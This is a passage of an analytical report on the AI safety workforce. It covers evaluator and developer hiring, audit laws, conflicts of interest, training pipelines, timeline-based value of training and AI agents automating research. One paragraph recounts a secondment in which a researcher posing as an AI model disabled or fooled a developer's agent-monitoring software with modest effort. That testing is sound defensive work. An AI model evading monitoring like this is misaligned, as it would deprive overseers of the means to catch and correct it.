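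A researcher who moves from an AI developer to an evaluator may do more valuable work there, because an evaluator can publish findings that a developer would prefer to keep quiet and can use the same tests on several companies' models. Her work may also be less valuable there, because only people inside a company can change how it trains its models. If she was doing capabilities work before, and that work was harmful, the gain from her move is larger because her earlier work had negative value.

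Developers can probably replace staff who leave for evaluators more easily than evaluators can replace staff who leave for developers. A developer has many applicants and plenty of money, so it can usually fill the post, while a nonprofit with 35 staff may take months to replace an experienced researcher. Two people swapping jobs would leave the totals unchanged, but a steady flow from evaluators to developers could do considerable damage.

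Recruiting people who weren't already doing safety work would be better still. Someone involved in METR's hiring has said that only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another person in the same online discussion disagreed, recognising about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, since some of those people were looking for projects or working on them without a full-time job. In that case, METR gave them a way to do more safety work but didn't bring them into the field.

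Immigration rules give METR one advantage in recruiting new people. As a nonprofit, it can sponsor certain American work visas without entering the annual lottery that companies face. METR might therefore be able to hire a researcher whom a company couldn't bring to the United States. Such a hire adds to the number of people doing safety work if the researcher had no similar job at home.

### How audit rules create jobs

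Until recently, developers could mostly choose whether to let evaluators in. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. A bill in Massachusetts would go much further, requiring an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks from its models about every four months. Legislators were still negotiating the bill's final text in mid-November.

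Other governments are preparing for audits but don't yet require as much. California enacted two laws in September, one on standards for organisations that verify AI companies' safety and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The state also asked a group of experts whether developers should have to host evaluators in their offices. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to judge both whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough and whether the developers follow them. Irwin thinks this Congress is unlikely to pass it.

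The most immediate demand for evaluators comes from voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The companies may compete with their own auditors for staff, since both need people who understand how advanced models can fail. Training an experienced evaluator also takes longer than signing a contract with an auditor, which a company can do in a few weeks.

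A rough formula shows how many people the Massachusetts rules might require:

Staff needed = companies × (evaluations a year × months of work per evaluation + months of work per annual audit) / 12

Apollo Research plans to work inside OpenAI for four months, and Irwin mentions an October announcement that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Suppose each evaluation takes six people four months, or 24 person-months, and each company's annual audit takes 12 person-months. With three evaluations a year, each company would need (3 × 24 + 12) / 12 = 7 full-time auditors, and six companies would need 42. If an evaluation took only six person-months, the six companies would need 15 auditors. If each company had two models that each needed three 24-person-month evaluations a year, they would need 78.

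Forty-two people is more than METR's entire staff in August, but only about 7% of the technical FTEs in the September 2025 count and about 2% of the people expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026. Strict audit rules could therefore cause a serious shortage of experienced evaluators while doing little for fellows looking for a first job.

Opinions differ on how fast the number of auditors can grow. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Frazier teaches some of the relevant skills, so he sees the shortage directly but also has an interest in pointing it out. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, thinks a concerted effort can solve the problem. Painter is more optimistic and expects clear rules or industry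 standards to attract people from AI companies and allow the field to expand very quickly.

Painter's argument plausibly applies to people who doubt that evaluators have much influence. If the law gave METR access to models and made companies respond to its findings, a researcher at OpenAI might think moving to METR was worth losing their shares. But most of the extra auditors would then come from developers' safety teams, and the public would gain only if the audits were worth more than the work those teams lost.

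The supply also depends on what the rules require auditors to do. To check whether a company kept its promises, as in Illinois, an auditor has to read records, interview staff and test procedures. An experienced auditor from finance or computer security could probably learn to do much of this. Fewer people can judge whether a new model might escape its developer's control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), co-written by Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and then founded AVERI, argues that AI needs independent auditors who can see confidential information, as other industries already have. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The first is close to today's limited testing, and the fourth would be rigorous enough to support a treaty between countries. Each higher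 level would presumably require more of the people who are hardest to find.

Representative Sara Jacobs told Transformer that she and Don Beyer were working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations could take over. This would give independent organisations time to train people, but the government would need experienced staff in the meantime and would have to compete for them with the employers in the table.

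### What LinkedIn's 91% measures

Exame's *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told the company's Talent Connect conference in late September 2026 that AI safety vacancies had risen by 91% in a year. Some reports reasonably describe this widely repeated figure as growth in demand for workers, but it doesn't mean that 91% more people have safety jobs, because employers can advertise more posts without filling them.

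LinkedIn's category is also much broader than AI safety in the sense used here. According to Glavcom's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, it covers technical research and testing, policy, compliance, and building safety features into products. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) lists jobs such as a child and family safety strategist at Google, paid up to $239,000, and a compliance manager at Meta, paid up to $209,000. This is useful work, but most of it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe, and few fellowships prepare people for it.

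The percentage also comes without the number of vacancies, so a 91% increase could mean growth from 1,000 to 1,910 or from 100,000 to 191,000. The growth is still notable because LinkedIn puts worldwide hiring 30% below its pre-pandemic level. LinkedIn published that comparison while launching a product for recruiters, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise how hard hiring has become.

The 91% is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to take a fellowship, because it could mean many more jobs checking chatbots for banks and almost no more at METR. It does suggest that people with some AI safety training have more places to use it outside the field, which benefits them more than the donors who paid for the training.

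### Auditors who might want to work for the companies they audit

Evaluators benefit from hiring people who know how AI companies work. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard, and Brundage spent years at OpenAI. Someone who has trained advanced models knows which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is evasive. If evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company, they would be more independent but probably less competent.

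The risk of biased evaluations is greatest when evaluators expect to move to a developer later. Suppose Priya is an evaluator who earns $400,000 and hopes to join Anthropic, where she would also get shares. If she is assessing an Anthropic model, she has a reason to avoid offending people she hopes to work with. She might give them the benefit of the doubt more often, hardly aware of that incentive. But a harsh, accurate report could also impress Anthropic, so the effect isn't certain.

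An evaluator could reduce the temptation by barring its staff from joining a company for a year after assessing it. But this waiting period would make people less willing to work for the evaluator unless it paid them more. METR promises in its conflict-of-interest policy to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure costs much less than a waiting period, but it leaves readers to guess how much a conflict mattered.

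Companies can also influence who assesses them. In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with the outside groups METR and Apollo Research, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models work. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they talk to. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to check who sees its secrets. But if it can reject individuals, an evaluator known for harsh criticism may become less useful to an employer that depends on access. Junior staff would have to worry about this even if OpenAI never rejected anyone.

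Contact with evaluators can also be risky for a company's employees. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Balesni said some former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them and may find it harder to recruit them.

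Money creates similar problems. METR refuses money from AI developers but accepts free computing power and access to models from them. AVERI has taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage sees this as a sign that insiders want more accountability, and they may well want it. But an organisation that depends on such donors would find it awkward to criticise their employers.

For-profit auditors paid by the companies they audit would have a stronger incentive to please them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares such auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a competitor if they didn't like the rating. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete similarly, on speed and cost. Auditors could cut costs by sending junior staff with little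 supervision, which would create entry-level jobs that the field badly lacks, but the audits would be worse and the junior staff would learn less.

### Four ways to staff public work

Governments could start by paying more, but they usually have to raise existing staff's pay too. Suppose an institute employs 100 researchers at £110,000 each and needs to offer £140,000 to attract ten more. Matching that for existing staff costs £3 million a year, and the new salaries add £1.4 million. Each additional researcher therefore costs £440,000 a year, and some may come from nonprofits that were already doing useful work. Raising pay for only a few senior posts would cost much less, and would probably do more good because experienced people can supervise others.

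Service obligations tie funding for training to a later job. The US CyberCorps scholarship, for example, requires computer security students to work for the government for as long as the scholarship funded their studies. A similar scheme for AI safety could require two years at a public institute or an independent evaluator, so that developers would not be the first to benefit from publicly funded training.

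The penalty for leaving would have to be large, though. Suppose a trainee owes £60,000 if she leaves early, and a developer offers her £100,000 a year more than the institute. After two years she could have repaid the debt and still be £140,000 better off before tax, and the developer might repay it for her. A much larger penalty would keep her, but it would also put off applicants with good alternatives and trap some people in jobs they were bad at. The obligation also achieves nothing if the institute has no suitable post for her when she finishes.

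Secondments lend people to another organisation for a while. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring with modest effort. METR learned things it couldn't have got from public documents, and Anthropic learned about weaknesses it could fix. Governments could borrow people from evaluators in the same way, particularly to train civil servants who already know computer security or regulation. An experienced evaluator who spends six months training four civil servants may add more to the field than she could in her usual job.

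Secondments from developers to governments are harder to justify. A developer's employee knows the technology, but she will soon return to a company that the government may need to regulate. Teaching or building general tests would create less of a conflict of interest than assessing her employer or its rivals.

Governments could also pay for training places inside evaluators and public institutes. These places would help most if the money covered supervisors, who are scarcer than applicants. If a senior researcher costs $600,000 a year and spends a third of her time guiding two juniors, supervision adds $100,000 a year to the cost of each place. If a grant covered only the juniors' salaries, the evaluator would have to pay for supervision itself or supervise them badly.

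Developers could pay for these training places through a levy, since they would benefit from having enough auditors. If six companies each paid $5 million a year, the $30 million would fund 100 places at $300,000 each, including supervision. The government would hand out the money, so neither the trainees nor their employers would owe their funding to a company they might have to criticise.

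## How long training takes to pay off

A levy on developers could pay for training places within months, but it wouldn't produce an experienced auditor for years. Someone has to raise the money, choose the trainees and teach them, and then the trainees have to find jobs and learn to do them well. By then, employers may want different skills, or AI may be doing the work.

### From a donor's decision to a new supervisor

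This is a rough timetable for a new fellowship that a donor decides to fund today. Programmes publish how long their training lasts, but most of the other durations are guesses.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the money | 3–12 months | Estimate |
| Recruiting and selecting | 3–5 months | Estimate; OpenAI announced its fellowship about five months before the start date |
| Training | 3–15 months | Published lengths, with or without an extension |
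| Finding a job | 1–6 months | Estimate |
| Becoming productive | 3–12 months | Estimate |
| Becoming able to supervise | 2–5 more years | Estimate |

On these figures, the donor waits one to four years for a productive employee and three to nine years for someone who can guide others. The stages often overlap, since fellows look for jobs during an extension and do some useful research before anyone hires them. An established programme with funds in reserve can skip the first stage.

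Doctorates take much longer. York's lasts four years, and *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) reports that American doctorates in biomedical science often take six or more. A donor who funds new doctoral places should therefore expect to wait at least five years for a graduate settled in a job.

### Shortage, then glut

When training takes years, a shortage of workers can turn into a surplus. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman used the cobweb model to describe how this happened to American engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the cycle. Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. New engineers take about four years to train, so pay rises sharply and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts students, who all graduate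 at about the same time. Pay then falls, people start talking about a glut, and enrolment drops, which leads to the next shortage.

The earlier supply and demand equations need only one change to produce this cycle. People now respond to the pay they saw when they began training, one period ago:

Supply: L(t) = e × w(t − 1)

Demand: L(t) = d − n × w(t)

As before, L and w are percentage changes in employment and pay. Suppose demand rises permanently by 12%, e is 0.5 and n is 1:

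| Training period | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12% | 0% |
| 1 | +6% | +6% |
| 2 | +9% | +3% |
| 3 | +7.5% | +4.5% |
| Eventually | +8% | +4% |

The first people to train expect a 12% rise in pay but get 6%, because too many others also trained. Each swing is e/n times as large as the one before, so here the swings halve every time. If e were larger than n, they would grow.

Students may be less short-sighted than this. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found that engineering enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the American data reasonably well. Students who expect many other graduates are less likely to enter the field because of a temporary rise in pay, so pay and employment fluctuate less. Immigration also reduces these fluctuations, because employers can bring in engineers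 from abroad within about a year.

In a discussion of Ryoo and Rosen's work published by the National Academies, participants pointed out that forecasting is harder over the length of a doctorate. AI safety fellowships are short enough for people to correct a mistake fairly quickly. The supply of supervisors is slower to change, because most of those who will be available in 2030 have already started.

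### When a research budget doubled and then stopped growing

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most American biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003, its budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2008) report that the budget then stayed nearly flat, and that by 2007 inflation had cut its value to 6.6% below the 2004 level.

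NIH received 24,151 applications for new and competing projects in 1998 and expected more than 46,000 in 2006, according to an article by its director quoted on the blog The Pump Handle. *Research Funding*, by the heads of three NIH institutes, reports that the share of applications that won a grant fell from 31% to 19% over the same years. The share fell even though those three institutes were supporting 44% more research projects in 2005 than in 1998.

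In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Jeremy Berg, who ran another NIH institute at the time, shows that applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. He also explains that money for new grants ran short so suddenly because NIH pays for most grants one year at a time, which means about three quarters of each year's grant money is already promised to projects that began earlier.

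Suppose a funder pays for 100 four-year grants at a time, of which 25 end each year, so it can make 25 new ones. If its budget rises by a quarter, it can make 50 new grants that year, 25 to replace those that ended and 25 from the extra money. If the budget then stays at the higher level, it can make only 25 the following year, so an applicant's chances halve even though the budget hasn't been cut.

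Some of the extra applications came from established researchers trying harder to keep their laboratories open. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. But the boom had also drawn in students. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to other careers, enrolment in doctoral programmes rose by about 3.4%. Enrolment had no clear relationship with pay or job growth six years later, when the students would be looking for work. This supports the cobweb model only weakly, because the test had just eight yearly observations.

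The same analysis found that each additional NIH-funded student was associated with about one additional enrollment that year. This association matters more for AI safety than the effect of pay. If a funded place is enough to bring someone in, the number of trainees depends heavily on how well donors predict demand, even if students think carefully about their careers.

The trainees of the boom years graduated into a flat job market. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) found that the extra spending led people to stay longer in postdocs, the temporary research jobs that follow a doctorate. Senior scientists gained from this, since postdoctoral researchers do much of the work in their laboratories. Scientists who won their first major NIH grant in 2005 were 42.9 years old on average, compared with 37.3 in the mid-1980s. That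 trend began long before the doubling, but the extra money didn't reverse it.

AI safety funding is growing faster than NIH's did, since Coefficient Giving's yearly total may more than double in 2026. If funding then levelled off, people finishing fellowships would probably suffer first, while established groups defended their grant renewals. Anthropic's new wealth could delay the levelling off, or make it more abrupt when it comes.

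Freeman and Van Reenen recommend growing steadily and putting part of each grant into a reserve for leaner years. They argue that doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles its costs. If the cost of disruption is the square of the number of people added in a year, adding ten people at once costs 100, but adding five in each of two years costs 50. A donor who expects to have many years should therefore spread the hiring out, though one who expects to have only two may reasonably accept the higher cost.

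### A shortage that employers stopped advertising

Demand can also fall without any change in funders' budgets. US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs between January and September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026). That was the lowest total in the four years that the staffing firm CyberSN has tracked, despite years of complaints about a shortage of cybersecurity workers.

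The drop looks larger because 2025 was unusually strong. Compared with 2024, it is only about 4%. Postings also don't measure hiring, and the figures don't show whether too many people had trained, so this isn't clear evidence of a cobweb. CyberSN's chief executive thinks turnover among company leaders explains much of the fall in advertisements for heads of security.

The mix of advertised jobs changed more than the total did over the two years. Advertisements for penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half in a year. Risk and compliance jobs grew from 9.4% of postings in 2023 to 14.8%, and advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled, to about 2,400. Someone who began a two-year course in penetration testing in 2024 would have finished when far fewer of those jobs were advertised, even though the whole market was only slightly smaller.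 An AI safety fellow who specialises in one kind of model evaluation runs a similar risk.

### What a deadline does to the value of training

AI adds a risk that engineers in 1958 didn't face, which is that the whole line of work may end. Let h be the hazard, the rate at which safety work stops mattering or AI takes it over. If h is constant, the chance that a person's work is still useful after t years is exp(−ht). Adding up those chances for every moment after a delay of L years gives:

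Expected useful years = exp(−hL) / h

An h of 0.2 means an 18% chance that the work ends within a year, and an average of five years left. Someone who needs half a year to become useful can then expect 4.5 useful years, and someone who needs five years can expect 1.8. If h is 0.5, the average falls to two years, and the first person can expect 1.6 useful years and the second about two months.

People who think carefully about AI disagree widely about how much time is left to make it safe. In late 2026, Rodriguez, in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, asked 80,000 Hours' audience to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thought the world could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, when AI companies might have models that exceed humans in every way and that nobody can control.

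Some of her evidence comes from METR, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord estimates 1.4 times from public test scores. It also reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If superintelligence would end the usefulness of safety work, his estimate implies an h of about 0.4.

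The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a very different forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, said 2047. The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which fits a constant h of about 0.02 well.

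For a trainee, though, 0.02 is almost certainly too low. The institute asked about AI that beats top professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A junior researcher could lose her job to AI long before AI outperformed the best lawyers and architects. The survey closed in May, before METR's finding, and its short-term forecasts already looked slow. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of three to four hours 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at three hours and six minutes.

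The table shows how much the disagreement matters. The column for h = 0.02 also assumes that the person retires in 35 years, which makes almost no difference in the other two columns.

| Delay before useful work | Useful years, h = 0.02 | Useful years, h = 0.2 | Useful years, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 23.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 20.4 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

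If h is 0.02, a five-year doctorate is worth the wait only if it makes someone at least 1.2 times as productive as a six-month route would, which is easy to believe. The required ratio rises to 2.5 if h is 0.2, and to more than nine if h is 0.5. These ratios are too high for doctorates on safety topics, because students also do research during the degree. If that research is worth half of a full-time researcher's from the second year on, the required ratio falls to 1.8 when h is 0.2 and 6.3 when h is 0.5.

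Rodriguez uses a starker calculation from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for short timelines. If only a year is left and changing careers takes three months, nine useful months remain, so waiting one month wastes more than 10% of them. The arithmetic is right but assumes a fixed deadline. With a constant h of 0.5, there is some chance of having much more time, and the loss from a month's delay is 4%. With an h of 0.02, it is about a third of 1%.

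Few people can be confident of any single h, and forecasts change in less time than it takes to finish a doctorate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Suppose someone thinks h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.5, and that a doctorate would make her 1.5 times as productive. Doing the doctorate would lose her 1.3 useful years in the fast scenario (h = 0.5) but gain her the equivalent of 5.9 in the slow one (h = 0.02). On a simple average, she should do the doctorate. The short route is better only if a year of work in the fast scenario is worth more than about 4.5 years in the slow one. That could well be true, since a small field would be facing an emergency. But the case for hurrying then depends on how much more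 each person can achieve in an emergency, as well as on the forecast.

### What AI agents already do

OpenAI's data on its own researchers give some idea of which skills AI will take over first. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

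Success varied widely with the kind of work. This table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report, given by *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
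| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Watching a training run is a typical job for a junior. Building a good evaluation is closer to what METR or Apollo Research needs, and agents still failed at that kind of work about seven times in ten. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents also struggle with experiment planning and research judgement, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

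Knowing when to trust an agent is therefore valuable. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and she can check an agent's attempt in half an hour. At a 46% success rate, she spends on average 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of about 30%. At March's lower success rate, she would have saved only 6%. But a beginner who needs an hour and a half to check the same attempt spends 3.1 hours on average, slightly more than the three hours the task takes without an agent. Agents therefore make experienced people more productive first, which is a problem for a field that already has too few experienced people and too many beginners.

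In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). They still credited people with most of the core ideas behind recent models, but one said he had no confidence that this advantage would last.

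At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Eight days' worth would cover the whole stipend that MATS lists for a fellow starting in January 2027. A mentor with good agents may wonder whether to spend an hour a week on a beginner. If many mentors decide against it, fewer people will learn to supervise either agents or humans.

Better agents haven't yet reduced the demand for safety researchers at OpenAI. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over. Much of the growth followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so more capable agents created some of the extra work. Demand could keep growing for a while, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a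 milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI met its previous target, an automated research intern by September 2026. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 would still be in her first year when the next target is due.

### Who gains if time is short, and who gains if it isn't

Short courses suit people who already have a useful skill and need to learn how it applies to AI safety. If h is high, these people and the employers who hire them gain most, because almost any longer training would use up the time available. Complete beginners gain much less, because they could finish a course in weeks and then spend a year looking for a supervisor.

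Zabel's three months include finding a job, which many people won't manage. Suppose 100 people each spend three months trying and 20 succeed. Together they have spent 25 years. At an h of 0.5 they can expect 35 useful years, but if displacement cancels half of that, the gain is about 18. At an h of 0.2, the gain is 48 years even with the same displacement. An urgent call to change careers works much better if employers have posts ready, and the people who answer it bear most of the loss if employers don't.

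If h is low, beginners gain more from a short course, because they have time afterwards to do a fellowship, take a junior job and become supervisors.

Hiring mid-career people works well under either view. An experienced security engineer or manager can start quickly and may help ease the shortage of supervisors. The new employer benefits most, and the public also benefits if the work is good. The previous employer loses out. Rodriguez openly asks people to leave work that saves children's lives, and suggests that they can return to it later. If her forecast is wrong, the charities they leave may lose good staff for little benefit.

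These people can lose more time to hesitation than to training. Rodriguez mentions Calum Best, who felt stuck for two years before moving from global health to AI safety. At an h of 0.2, a two-year delay reduces the expected useful time by a third, and at 0.5 by 63%. A donor could shorten that delay by guaranteeing someone's salary for a trial period, which may achieve more than another course.

If h is low, doctorates benefit students, universities and later employers. If h is high, universities still get several years of research, and students still get a stipend and a qualification. The donor and the public then lose most, because they were paying for the work students would do after graduating.

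Donors can also pay for current doctoral students to switch to safety research. A student who switches in the third year of a machine learning doctorate can be doing useful safety research within months and be ready for a job in a year or two. Paying for that switch doesn't increase the number of doctoral students, but at an h of 0.5, someone who is ready in one year can expect more than seven times as many useful years afterwards as someone who is ready in five.
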